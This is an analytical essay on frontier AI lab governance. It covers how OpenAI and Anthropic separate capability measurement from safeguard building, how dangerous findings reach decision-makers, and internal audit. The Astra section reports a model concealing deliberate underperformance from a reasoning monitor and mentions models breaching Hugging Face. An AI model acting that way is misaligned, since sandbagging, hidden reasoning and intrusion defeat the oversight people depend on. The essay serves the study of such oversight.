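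Spreading the work across teams could have made OpenAI's evaluators more independent than in 2023, if the team running evaluations and the team building safeguards had reported to different executives. But there is some evidence that they shared a manager. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Heidecke's work as head of Safety Systems covered preparedness evaluations as well as model alignment and rule-based rewards, a way of training models to follow written safety rules. He held the job from 2024 to 2026, but the report does not date each responsibility, so it is unclear exactly when he began overseeing both kinds of work.

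The arrangement seems to have confused some staff. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. Someone in that position would have found it very hard to challenge a doubtful hazard estimate, however independent they were.

### One manager for both jobs

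In late December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company was looking for a new head of Preparedness. *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) named Mądry as the previous head, although Candela had held the post after him. The mistake may have arisen because the post had been vacant for so long or because Candela had left quietly.

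OpenAI's job advertisement *Head of Preparedness* placed the role inside Safety Systems and described its holder as the "directly responsible leader" for capability evaluations, threat models and safeguards. The new head would lead the development of tests, guide how the results were interpreted and oversee the design of safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. They would also refine the framework that sets the thresholds.

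This was a big change from 2023, when Preparedness mainly collected proposals from the people who would build the safeguards. Now the person deciding how to interpret a borderline biology score would also have to find engineers to build the safeguards if the rating was "High". Altman, as Rogelberg quotes him, explained that OpenAI already had "a strong foundation of measuring growing capabilities" and needed to better understand how people could abuse them and how to limit the harm. OpenAI seems to have combined the jobs because it wanted the measurements to lead to action.

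The advertisement may overstate how much control the new head would have. OpenAI described a "small, high-impact team" and asked for someone who could build and coordinate safeguards with others, so other teams might have kept much of the engineering. Someone who only coordinates builders has less to gain from a low dangerous-capability score than someone whose own staff must build the safeguards.

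Some jobs below that level combined the work even more closely. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, an undated advertisement for a job on the Preparedness team, asks for someone to develop new safeguards, build evaluations of the risks and design attacks to test the company's safety systems. One person could therefore measure a danger, build the protection against it and help to test that protection. OpenAI presumably has colleagues check the work, but a conflict of interest at this level could remain however the company rearranged the managers above.

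OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, another undated job advertisement, describes a role working with evaluators so that their tests cover the most severe risks, and with the biology and cybersecurity leads to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. A mistake about how an attacker would behave could then reach both groups at once, but a correction could also reach them both.

At OpenAI, the jobs of measuring dangerous capabilities and building safeguards both came with shares in the company, as did the job of the head. The evaluators would still have a financial interest in OpenAI's commercial success if they had a different boss from the builders.

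Zico Kolter, the OpenAI board member who chairs its safety committee, described a slightly different structure. According to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a repost of coverage by The Verge, Kolter said that the Safety Systems team worked on guardrails and evaluations, while Preparedness dealt with the framework. About 200 people worked on safety in all. Kolter's account places Preparedness alongside Safety Systems, while the advertisements place it inside, perhaps because OpenAI uses "Safety Systems" for both a team and a larger organisation. In both accounts, the people who evaluated the models and the people who built the guardrails worked very close together.

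### Safety moves under research

In the first half of 2026, Altman then stopped directly overseeing safety and security at OpenAI. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which summarises a report by The Information, chief research officer Mark Chen took over safety and president Greg Brockman took over security.

This divided the safeguards between two executives. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions would have come under Chen, and the protection of the model's files under Brockman. The people measuring dangerous capabilities shared a manager with the filter's builders somewhere below Chen, but the first manager they shared with the security staff was Altman. OpenAI therefore separated measurement more from security than from the filter, apparently unintentionally.

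In July, Heidecke told staff that he was leaving. Zeff, a reporter at *Wired*, saw a memo in which Chen announced that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, the head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness. Dylan Scandinaro, whom the company had hired from Anthropic in February, held that post.

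Chen said OpenAI merged the teams because it was training models faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to *Wired*, Chen added that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

The first point is fairly convincing, since safeguards take time to build, but early warning doesn't require a shared boss. Chen could have invited the safety teams to the researchers' planning meetings and given them the same test results while leaving their pay and budget with someone else. A shared boss can, however, settle a dispute in an afternoon, for example over whether researchers or evaluators get the computing time.

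According to The Next Web, critics object that a safety team inside research has less structural independence and less power to delay a product. This is plausible, since the executive in charge of research is usually judged by the models it produces. But the critics have not shown that the July merger weakened any particular evaluation. Gizmodo, in a sardonic article about how often OpenAI loses its safety leaders, acknowledged having no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. It also suggested a more charitable explanation, that a young industry is still working out where in the process safety work belongs.

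OpenAI's measurers lost most of their independence from the people who build safeguards before the July merger. This had happened by December 2025 at the latest, when OpenAI advertised for one person to run both jobs. The changes of 2026 instead reduced the measurers' distance from the people who train the models. That distance may already have been small, because Palazzolo's account of Mądry's reassignment in 2024 can be read to mean that he was already working in the research organisation.

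Reversing the July merger would therefore not have restored the 2023 division. If Safety Systems had gone back to reporting to Altman, the head of Preparedness would still have been responsible for both the hazard estimate and the safeguards. OpenAI could have kept safety under Glaese and still divided the work by giving evaluations and safeguards to two people of equal rank.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

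In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after models it was testing had attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling the technology site The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report as of 18 August, when The Next Web added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

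OpenAI continues its preparedness work and has divided it by subject among senior staff. An OpenAI spokesperson listed research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, and said they all report to Jain, "our head of safety". Scandinaro stayed at the company but moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

Whether these people still make up a team called Preparedness is disputed. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement, since OpenAI does not mention a head of Preparedness in its denial, and a group can keep its name after its leader moves on and its members report to someone else. It would be more useful to know whether anyone below Jain is still responsible for comparing risks across subjects, which the denial does not cover.

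The original article in The Next Web also warned that no single team now had a complete view, and that decisions about dangerous models had passed to people on the teams that ship the product. OpenAI's reply weakens both claims, because the subject leaders all report directly to Jain, who runs safety, not a product. The Next Web did not change the article but admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

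Brockman defended the restructuring much as Chen had defended the July merger. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, he said that the company's advances called for "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. The Next Web also argued that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, while specialists who sit beside the engineers are harder to ignore.

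None of this shows whether each subject leader now runs both the evaluations and the safeguards. They probably do, because the old team did both and OpenAI handed over its responsibilities by subject. If so, the people who measure the dangers in each field would still work under the same leader as those who build the safeguards. Heron's biology leader, for example, would estimate how much the model helps an attacker and also oversee the filter meant to prevent that help.

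Dividing the work this way keeps each field's few experts together, and they don't have to explain their work to a manager who specialises in something else. But three leaders may come to apply the thresholds differently. The biologist might rate a model High if it could plausibly help a novice, while the cybersecurity leader waits until a model can carry out a complete attack. A head of Preparedness would have been well placed to notice such a difference. That task now falls to Jain, who also runs the rest of safety.

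OpenAI's frequent leadership changes may have affected the measurements as much as its structural changes did. Mądry ran Preparedness for about seven months after the first framework came out, Candela for about eight and Scandinaro for about five. The post seems to have been empty for most of the year between Candela and Scandinaro, roughly a third of the time from December 2023 to July 2026. Someone who has led a team for five months has seen few releases and built up little authority to contest one. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Agarwal also left in July. Within a few weeks, OpenAI had thus lost its head of Safety Systems and the person who had led its advisory group in 2025, and had moved its head of Preparedness to a narrower job.

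Executives were also leaving other parts of the company, including the heads of revenue and applications, so the turnover is weak evidence of a campaign against safety. But the turnover still makes the formal structure a poor guide to how independent the measurers were, because a team whose leader changes every few months depends heavily on the executive who picks the next one.

### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

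Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team that tests the limits of its models' abilities. The team's website covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. In 2025, the team worked with the company Pattern Labs on cyber evaluations of two Claude 4 models. It also entered Claude in hacking competitions designed mainly for people, where Claude often finished in the top quarter but fell behind the best human teams on the hardest problems.

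Nearly everything the site listed for that year was about what models can do. One article, on biology, argued that developers need to both evaluate the risk and safeguard against it. These publications make the Frontier Red Team look much more like a measurement team than like OpenAI's Preparedness team in its later form. But the team's members may have helped build safeguards without publishing anything about it.

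In March 2026 Anthropic announced that the team would join the Anthropic Institute, a new body within the company. The institute also took in the Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the institute as Head of Public Benefit. Its purpose is to tell the world what Anthropic is learning about the challenges of powerful AI and to work with outsiders on those challenges.

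All three had been research teams, so the move probably put the Frontier Red Team further from the people who train Claude. Its effect on the team's independence from the people who build safeguards is less certain. Anthropic's announcement does not mention the Safeguards team, which works on preventing misuse. If that team stayed outside the institute, the two teams' closest shared manager would be someone above Clark. But they may also have had different managers before March, in which case the move did little to separate them further.

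Anthropic also did not say in the announcement who runs the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Frontier Red Team could have contributed some of those tests while other staff ran the rest. The move alone therefore does not show that Anthropic now has an independent unit producing its official hazard estimates.

A team that is separate from the builders can have less access to information and less influence. Anthropic promises that the institute will have access to information that only the developers of frontier models have, but it gives only a general assurance that what the institute learns from the public will affect how the company acts. In the announcement, Anthropic names a new employee, Zoë Hitzig, who will connect the institute's economic research to model training, but mentions no similar link between the Frontier Red Team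 and the people who build safeguards. The two groups may well talk every day anyway.

A public role could also lead the institute's staff to prefer striking results without noticing, just as builders may come to prefer reassuring ones. In the same announcement, Anthropic predicted that AI would progress far more dramatically in the next two years than in the previous five, and a finding that Claude has acquired an alarming new skill would support that prediction. Publishing does, however, let outsiders criticise the results. Anthropic promises candour, but the announcement does not give the institute a right to publish findings that the rest of the company would rather keep private.

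OpenAI and Anthropic changed their structures within months of each other, but we can't yet learn much about the effects by comparing how well their evaluations turned out. The companies have different models, tests and staff, and any difference in the results could come from those.

The table gives the lowest-ranking manager whom the measurers and builders appear to share, because that is the first person who can trade off one team's interests against the other's. Where the evidence is inconclusive, the table gives the most likely candidates.

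| Company | Measurement team | Safeguards team | Lowest shared manager | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness | Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and others | Not named in the framework | December 2023 |
| OpenAI | Several teams | Several teams | Possibly Johannes Heidecke, head of Safety Systems | April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness, inside Safety Systems | Preparedness, working with other teams | The head of Preparedness, a post then vacant | December 2025 |
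| OpenAI | Preparedness | Preparedness, working with other teams | Probably Dylan Scandinaro, head of Preparedness | July 2026, at the merger |
| OpenAI | Staff under separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement | Probably the same staff, working with other teams | Each subject's leader if that person runs both jobs, otherwise probably Saachi Jain | August 2026 |
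| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team, inside the Anthropic Institute, for at least some tests | Safeguards team | Someone above Jack Clark, if the Safeguards team is outside the institute | March 2026 |

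## From a worrying result to a decision: who can delay or stop a release

A measurement team can have its own executive, its own budget and no stake in the safeguards, and still have no effect on a release. The surveillance division at the rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied saw that many top ratings were too generous, but the agency seems to have ignored the finding. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator knew how slowly a test pilot had responded in the simulator, but the regulator apparently never heard about it. Neither finding had a working escalation path, which is a route to someone with the power to delay or stop a release.

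The path a finding takes to the person who decides can matter a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test would catch a dangerous ability in Heron 90% of the time. The finding then goes through three people, each of whom passes it on undiluted 80% of the time. The chance that it reaches the person who decides undiluted is 0.9 × 0.8³, or 46%. A perfect test would raise that only to 51%.

### OpenAI's route from report to board

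OpenAI's process starts with a Capabilities Report, which the company requires for every model its Preparedness Framework covers. Whoever compiles the report has some control over what everyone later in the process will know. A manager who dislikes a result can't easily leave out a score from a standard test, but could leave out a tester's remark that the model seemed to be holding back.

The Safety Advisory Group, which receives the report, has considerable power over the assessment. It decides whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, and it can order more tests before ruling on whether the model has reached the threshold. Once it also has the Safeguards Report, it can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still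 reducing the risk.

The group has much less power over the release itself:

- OpenAI's leadership, which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair.
- Leadership decides whether to reappoint members when their one-year terms end.
- The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a majority of members can't necessarily prevail.
- The group only advises leadership, which can also decide without the group taking part. In OpenAI's words, the group cannot "filibuster".

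The last rule has a sensible purpose, because without it a committee could block a decision indefinitely by never finishing its review. But OpenAI doesn't limit the rule to emergencies, for which it has a separate fast track, so leadership could release a model while the group was still waiting for a test result. The one-year terms also make it easy to remove an inconvenient member, since not reappointing someone attracts less attention than dismissing them.

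OpenAI does not say who may act as the chief executive's delegate. If the delegate were the executive in charge of research, the measurers' findings would go to someone whose main job is to produce new models. Separating the measurers from the safeguards team would not prevent this.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But OpenAI does not promise to tell the committee before a release that leadership has rejected the group's advice. Suppose the group recommends on Monday that Heron wait a month, the chief executive overrules it on Tuesday, and customers have the model by Thursday. A committee that finds out three weeks later can still make the company withdraw Heron from its own service, but it could do very little if the company had published the weights.

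The committee has become more independent of the people it oversees. Altman left it in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). It now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and it oversees safety and security at both. The foundation made commitments about its governance during reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which ended in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general said in a statement at the time that the committee can require further protections, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.

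A few directors at OpenAI have a veto, but they depend on others to tell them when to use it. The directors are also not entirely free of commercial interests, because the foundation owns a large share of the company.

### The May 2026 governance framework

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's own decisions. The Governance Framework's only information on who approves a release is a reference to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on decision-making.

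The new document makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee "systemic" risk for EU purposes, which includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That threshold is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's.

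In principle, a second board gives a worried employee one more place to take a warning. But OpenAI does not say that the Irish directors must approve a European release, or that anyone who measures dangerous capabilities reports to them. And if Heron caused a disaster, a regulator would know which company to fine, but not which person had read the Capabilities Report and decided to go ahead with the release.

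The document also contains a less prominent promise by OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. This may help measurers more than the document's more prominent promises. Suppose the justification for releasing Heron assumes that novices can't get past a particular laboratory step. A tester who later finds that they can won't have to reopen the whole argument, because the company has already agreed that the finding matters.

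Measurers have less influence over the rules themselves. The advisory group, executive leadership and the holders of five named posts can propose changes to the governance framework. One of those posts, head of Preparedness, may have been vacant since the summer reorganisation. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process and determine which changes are needed. Material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board for oversight, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days.

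### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a share in the decision. Under the 2025 version of its policy, the officer and the chief executive judged the two reports together. Before going ahead with a release, they had to share their decision and the report behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic designed the trust to choose a majority of the company's directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

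The rewritten policy of February 2026 keeps the officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust in the decision process, and the combined Risk Report is now the main document for them to consider. On paper, an officer who shares the decision has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, which leadership can overrule or leave out. Telling the board before a release is also better than only giving it the right to ask.

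Much depends on who the officer is. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. A chief executive can't easily ignore a co-founder, but might ignore a junior compliance officer. However, a chief science officer also has a large stake in the models' success. Under banks' guidance on effective challenge, challengers needed both influence and an incentive to find faults, and it is hard to find someone inside an AI company with plenty of both.

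Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy. Under the 2025 version, these complaints went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer had a separate route to the board. This is slightly awkward, because someone who thought the company had approved a weak report would normally complain to one of the two people who approved it, unless they were willing to accuse the officer of misconduct.

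The February 2026 rewrite also dropped Anthropic's commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had previously committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to manage them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). People now have to decide whether to stop after a result that would once have triggered a pause, so their independence matters more than it did.

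Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the response plan goes to committees such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or a compliance council at Google. An outsider can't tell from this which person could refuse a release, or what happens if two councils disagree. An early edition of METR's comparison, covering these three companies, found that all of them had set conditions for halting development or deployment, but had expressed only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

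### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's route had its most important public test with Astra, a few weeks after another of the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of that breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). No escalation path could have helped during that week, because nobody had a finding to escalate. Astra was not involved in the breach, but the breach caused some of the delays in the table.

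| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability | Announced the finding the next day, tightened security and paused work on Astra that fell short of the new controls |
| 18 August | The finding was still preliminary | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said its largest planned training run remained on hold |
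| 28 August | The new requirements for large training runs were in place | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | Announced limits on who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities |
| 3 September | No change | Released Astra |

OpenAI chose to slow down. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. Axios suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

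The evidence for the rating was strong but open to dispute. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to build its attack on a widely used browser, with the company's experts supervising but giving it no ideas. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. It scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in the model's training data.

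Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before release, reported less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

 

The challenges vary widely in difficulty, and neither model solved any of the seven in the top category.

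OpenAI's definition of Critical requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Someone who wanted a lower rating could have argued from Irregular's result that one browser and one operating system are not many. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which is a good sign. But by 1 September it had already done most of the extra work that a Critical rating called for, so the rating left less to do than it would have a month earlier.

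It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models. Its April 2025 framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it paused the work that fell short of its new controls but continued smaller-scale work under them, and it released Astra before it finished revising the framework. One could argue that the controls announced on 7 August were the missing standard, or that OpenAI wrote the standard while the model it applied to was waiting for release. Even when people follow a rule, they have a good deal of power if they also decide what it requires.

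OpenAI has said little about who those people were. Its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September use "we" throughout. The system card adds that the internal Safeguards Report informed the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. That confirms that the group took part, but leaves several questions open:

- Did the chief executive make the final decision, or a delegate?
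- Did the group recommend the release as it happened, or with conditions that leadership changed?
- Did any member of the group, or anyone on the testing teams, object?
- Did the Safety and Security Committee review the decision before 3 September?

Without those answers, we can't tell from this case how much influence the advisory group has. The group could have brought about the August slowdown, or a cautious chief executive could have made the same decision without it. A case where the group wanted to wait and leadership did not would tell us more, but outsiders might never hear about it.

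Someone also had to decide whether Astra was safe enough to sell, which tests alone could not settle. It misbehaved less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was better at hiding its reasoning and so could conceal misbehaviour more easily. In tests that tempted the models to break into surrounding systems, Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of them and Astra in none. When testers told each model to underperform on a set of questions and conceal it, a monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On 9 September OpenAI amended the system card to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

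### Ways around a blocked manager

A measurer whose manager doesn't pass on a result needs another way to reach someone who can act. In the example at the start, a finding about Heron reached the decision-maker 46% of the time. If a second route got a detected danger to the board half the time, and the two routes failed independently, someone with power would hear about the danger 68% of the time. That is a much bigger improvement than a perfect test would bring. Real routes won't fail independently, because the same fear of missing a launch date can silence people on both.

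Direct access to the board is the most powerful of these routes because the board can reverse a decision. It works best as a routine. If the head of measurement meets the Safety and Security Committee every month without other executives present, nobody can treat the meeting as disloyal, whereas asking for a special meeting amounts to an accusation. OpenAI's 2023 framework partly provided this routine access through a monthly report to the board. Under version 2, the committee can demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for.

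Directors also need to understand what they hear. Paul Christiano, who has worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, is likely to notice if a borderline score depends on a questionable choice about failed attempts. He joined the committee on 9 September (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026), six days after Astra's release.

A more modest measure is to record dissent. The head of measurement writes down whether they agree with the final rating, and the note goes to the decision-maker and the board with the recommendation. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, but does not mention minority views. Since the chair has the final word, leadership could receive the same recommendation from a divided group as from a unanimous one.

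A written objection does not by itself stop a release. NASA launched *Discovery* against the advice of its chief engineer and head of safety. But when an objection is in writing, the person who goes ahead can't later claim not to have known, and the next investigator has something to check. The risk is that people start writing objections to protect themselves, and a decision-maker who receives one with every release will stop reading them.

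Whistleblower protection is for cases where the internal routes have failed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a measurement team. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter.

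Those intervals are long for AI releases. Astra went from a provisional warning to public release in 27 days, so a concern raised through the anonymous channel on 7 August might not have reached the directors until customers had been using the model for weeks. Anonymity is also hard to preserve in a small team. If only three people ran the virology tests on Heron, their manager can probably guess who complained about the tests.

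Under SB 53, a measurer who sees a manager delete an alarming result has a strong claim to protection. One who thinks the advisory group misjudged a score of 61 may only have a professional disagreement, and would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the misjudgment created a specific and substantial danger. OpenAI's internal channel is broader, because any employee can use it to raise concerns about how the company implements the Preparedness Framework, not only about violations, but those complaints go back to the company. SB 53 protects the person who gives the warning, but it doesn't give the attorney general broad power to stop a release while someone investigates.

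### Veto or advice

If advice is so easy to override, one obvious remedy is to let the measurement team stop a release. A chief executive with a launch date will be tempted to find reasons why a particular warning doesn't apply, and a veto removes the temptation. Product managers are also likely to involve the measurement team sooner if they know it can stop a release. The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident proposed a similar authority for NASA, though that one would also have set the safety standards.

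The main objection is that a veto moves the pressure from the decision to the measurement. People who want to release Heron can argue openly with leadership if leadership can overrule a High rating, but if the rating alone stops the release, they have to get the rating changed. They might question the elicitation, ask for another run, or make sure that the next head of measurement is someone more likely to give the rating they want. Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS determined how much further analysis the software needed, and Boeing got that rating wrong.

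An example with invented numbers shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose Heron is dangerous, and a High rating that leads to a delay would cost the company $100 million. An executive could pressure the measurers to lower the rating. This would work half the time, but the executive counts the risk of embarrassing exposure as a $40 million cost.

If the team only advises, and leadership follows its advice 60% of the time, pressuring the team saves an expected $30 million (0.5 × 0.6 × $100 million). That isn't worth the risk, so the executive doesn't pressure the team, and the company delays Heron 60% of the time. If the team has a veto, the expected saving rises to $50 million, so the executive does pressure it. The company then delays Heron only 50% of the time, which means the veto makes a dangerous release more likely.

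Now suppose the measurers have their own budget, fix their cut-offs in advance and have another team repeat some of their tests, so that pressure works only one time in five. Pressuring them then saves just $20 million even if they have a veto, so the executive doesn't try, and the company delays Heron every time. A veto is therefore most useful to a team that is already hard to influence, and can backfire for one that isn't. The example assumes that people apply pressure deliberately, after judging whether it is worthwhile. Experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that much of the bias is sincere. Sincere bias doesn't depend on anyone making that judgment, so it could distort advice as well as vetoes.

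A veto over releases is also hard for the measurers to use well, particularly if they are separate from the safeguards team. A high hazard doesn't by itself make a release wrong, since the safeguards may be good enough, as OpenAI judged they were for Astra. To use the veto sensibly, the measurers would have to judge the safeguards too, and they would soon be doing much of the work the company had separated them from.

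Giving the measurement team a narrower power, the final say on its own estimate, would avoid most of this. Leadership could accept the risk of releasing Heron, but could not change the number or keep sending the report back until the number came down. A chief executive who wanted to release Heron despite a High rating would have to leave the rating on file and explain to the board why the safeguards were sufficient. There would still be pressure on the measurement, but less, because a high number alone would no longer stop the release.

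The team could also have the power to delay a release briefly. OpenAI introduced a comparable rule for its internal work after the Hugging Face breach. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the release process, by contrast, leadership can go ahead without waiting for the advisory group.

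Postponing a launch costs much more than pausing a training run for an afternoon, so the rule would need adapting. The head of measurement might be able to hold a release for ten working days, during which the Safety and Security Committee would have to hear the case and decide. The hold would expire if the committee did nothing, which addresses OpenAI's concern about filibusters. The hold would also guarantee that the people with the power to reverse a decision heard about the dispute before the model was released. Each hold would lose the company money and goodwill, so a team that used one for every borderline score would probably not keep the power for long.

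## Checks by people outside both teams

A company could let one team both measure a model's dangers and build its safeguards, and have an internal auditor, an outside evaluator or a government official check the hazard estimate. None of these checkers would have to build a filter if Heron turned out to be dangerous, so they have less reason than the builders to hope for a low score. But they know less about the tests than the people who ran them, and their check is worth little unless they can learn most of what they're missing.

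### Where the two teams fall in the three lines

Many large companies, especially banks, organise risk management in "three lines". The first line makes the product and manages the risks it creates. The second line advises the first, and monitors and challenges how it manages those risks. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) worked out how an AI company could apply this structure.

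In Schuett's version, the first line does most of the tasks Heron needs done. Research and product managers identify the risks, estimate how likely and severe they are, and reduce them, for example by training the AI model further or limiting who can use it. The measurement and safeguards teams would both be in this first line, and Schuett's version doesn't require them to be different people. The second line would mainly be risk managers and lawyers, with a chief risk officer responsible for the whole process.

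Others might put the measurers in the second line, because a chief risk officer who employs no biologists would struggle to challenge a biology score. Schuett leans against giving second-line duties to technical safety and governance teams, since these teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. Attacks on a company's own systems are even harder to place. In Schuett's examples, the first line might do penetration testing, the second might advise on how to attack a safety filter, and the third might hire attackers to find what the other two missed.

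Schuett's treatment of lawyers suggests how to decide which line a measurement team belongs to. Lawyers are in the first line if they are responsible for making the company comply with the law, and in the second if they only advise. By the same test, a measurement team that only estimates hazards and questions other people's assumptions is in the second line. If its head is also responsible for safeguards, as in the job OpenAI advertised in December 2025, the team moves into the first line. The company then has a conflict of interest and needs someone else who understands the tests to question the team's assumptions.

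That may be difficult, because critics of the three lines model complain most about the second line. Schuett cites Arndorfer and Minto, who argued in 2015 that second-line staff are often too close to the people making the profits and often lack the skills to challenge them. Second-line staff may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Banks' guidance on effective challenge was meant to deal with the same problems by calling for competence and influence as well as independence.

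The three lines model is still popular. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who had heard of it said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk, so this popularity is about the best evidence for the model. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing risk.

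The Gujarat trial randomised how hundreds of factories dealt with their auditors, so Schuett is too pessimistic in suggesting that the evidence is thin partly because nobody can run randomised trials of how companies organise themselves. But the trial needed a regulator with the power to impose the rules, and there were far more factories than there are frontier AI companies.

### What an internal auditor could catch

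Schuett's best argument for internal audit is that it gives the board its own source of information. Directors who aren't executives work part-time and would otherwise depend on the executives for information, including about how well the executives are managing risk. A body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could benefit from an internal auditor.

An auditor could catch some distortions without knowing any biology. Suppose Heron's testers make 200 attempts at a set of laboratory problems and 120 succeed, a score of 60, which is exactly the warning level. They then discard 12 of the successes because of supposed faults in the test, which lowers the score to 57 (108 successes in 188 attempts). An auditor who picks 40 of the original 200 attempts at random has about a 94% chance of picking at least one of the discarded ones. The auditor can then ask who discarded it, when, and whether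 they had already seen the score, though the auditor might need a biologist to judge the answer.

This only works if the system logs every attempt automatically and the testers can't edit the log. It also covers only what the team did. If the threat model left out novices who have instructions but keep failing at the bench, nobody will have run tests for that case, and Heron's records won't show the omission. An auditor could still check that someone outside the team had reviewed the threat model. Internal audit is therefore a reasonable substitute for separation when the concern is how a team counts odd results or when it stops testing, but a poor one when the concern is which tests it thought to run.

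Schuett acknowledges that in other industries people often think internal auditors intervene too late or side with the managers they are supposed to watch. Finding a problem may not be enough either. Internal auditors at Barings found one before the bank collapsed, but the collapse still happened. Schuett attributes such failures to how companies set up internal audit and whom they hire. That may be right, but it makes it rather hard to disprove the claim that internal audit works.

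In 2022, none of the big technology companies or smaller AI laboratories appeared to have adopted the three lines model. The big companies did have internal auditors, but they mostly ignored AI's risks to society. A smaller laboratory would have to create an internal audit function, and Schuett thought one person might be enough to start with.

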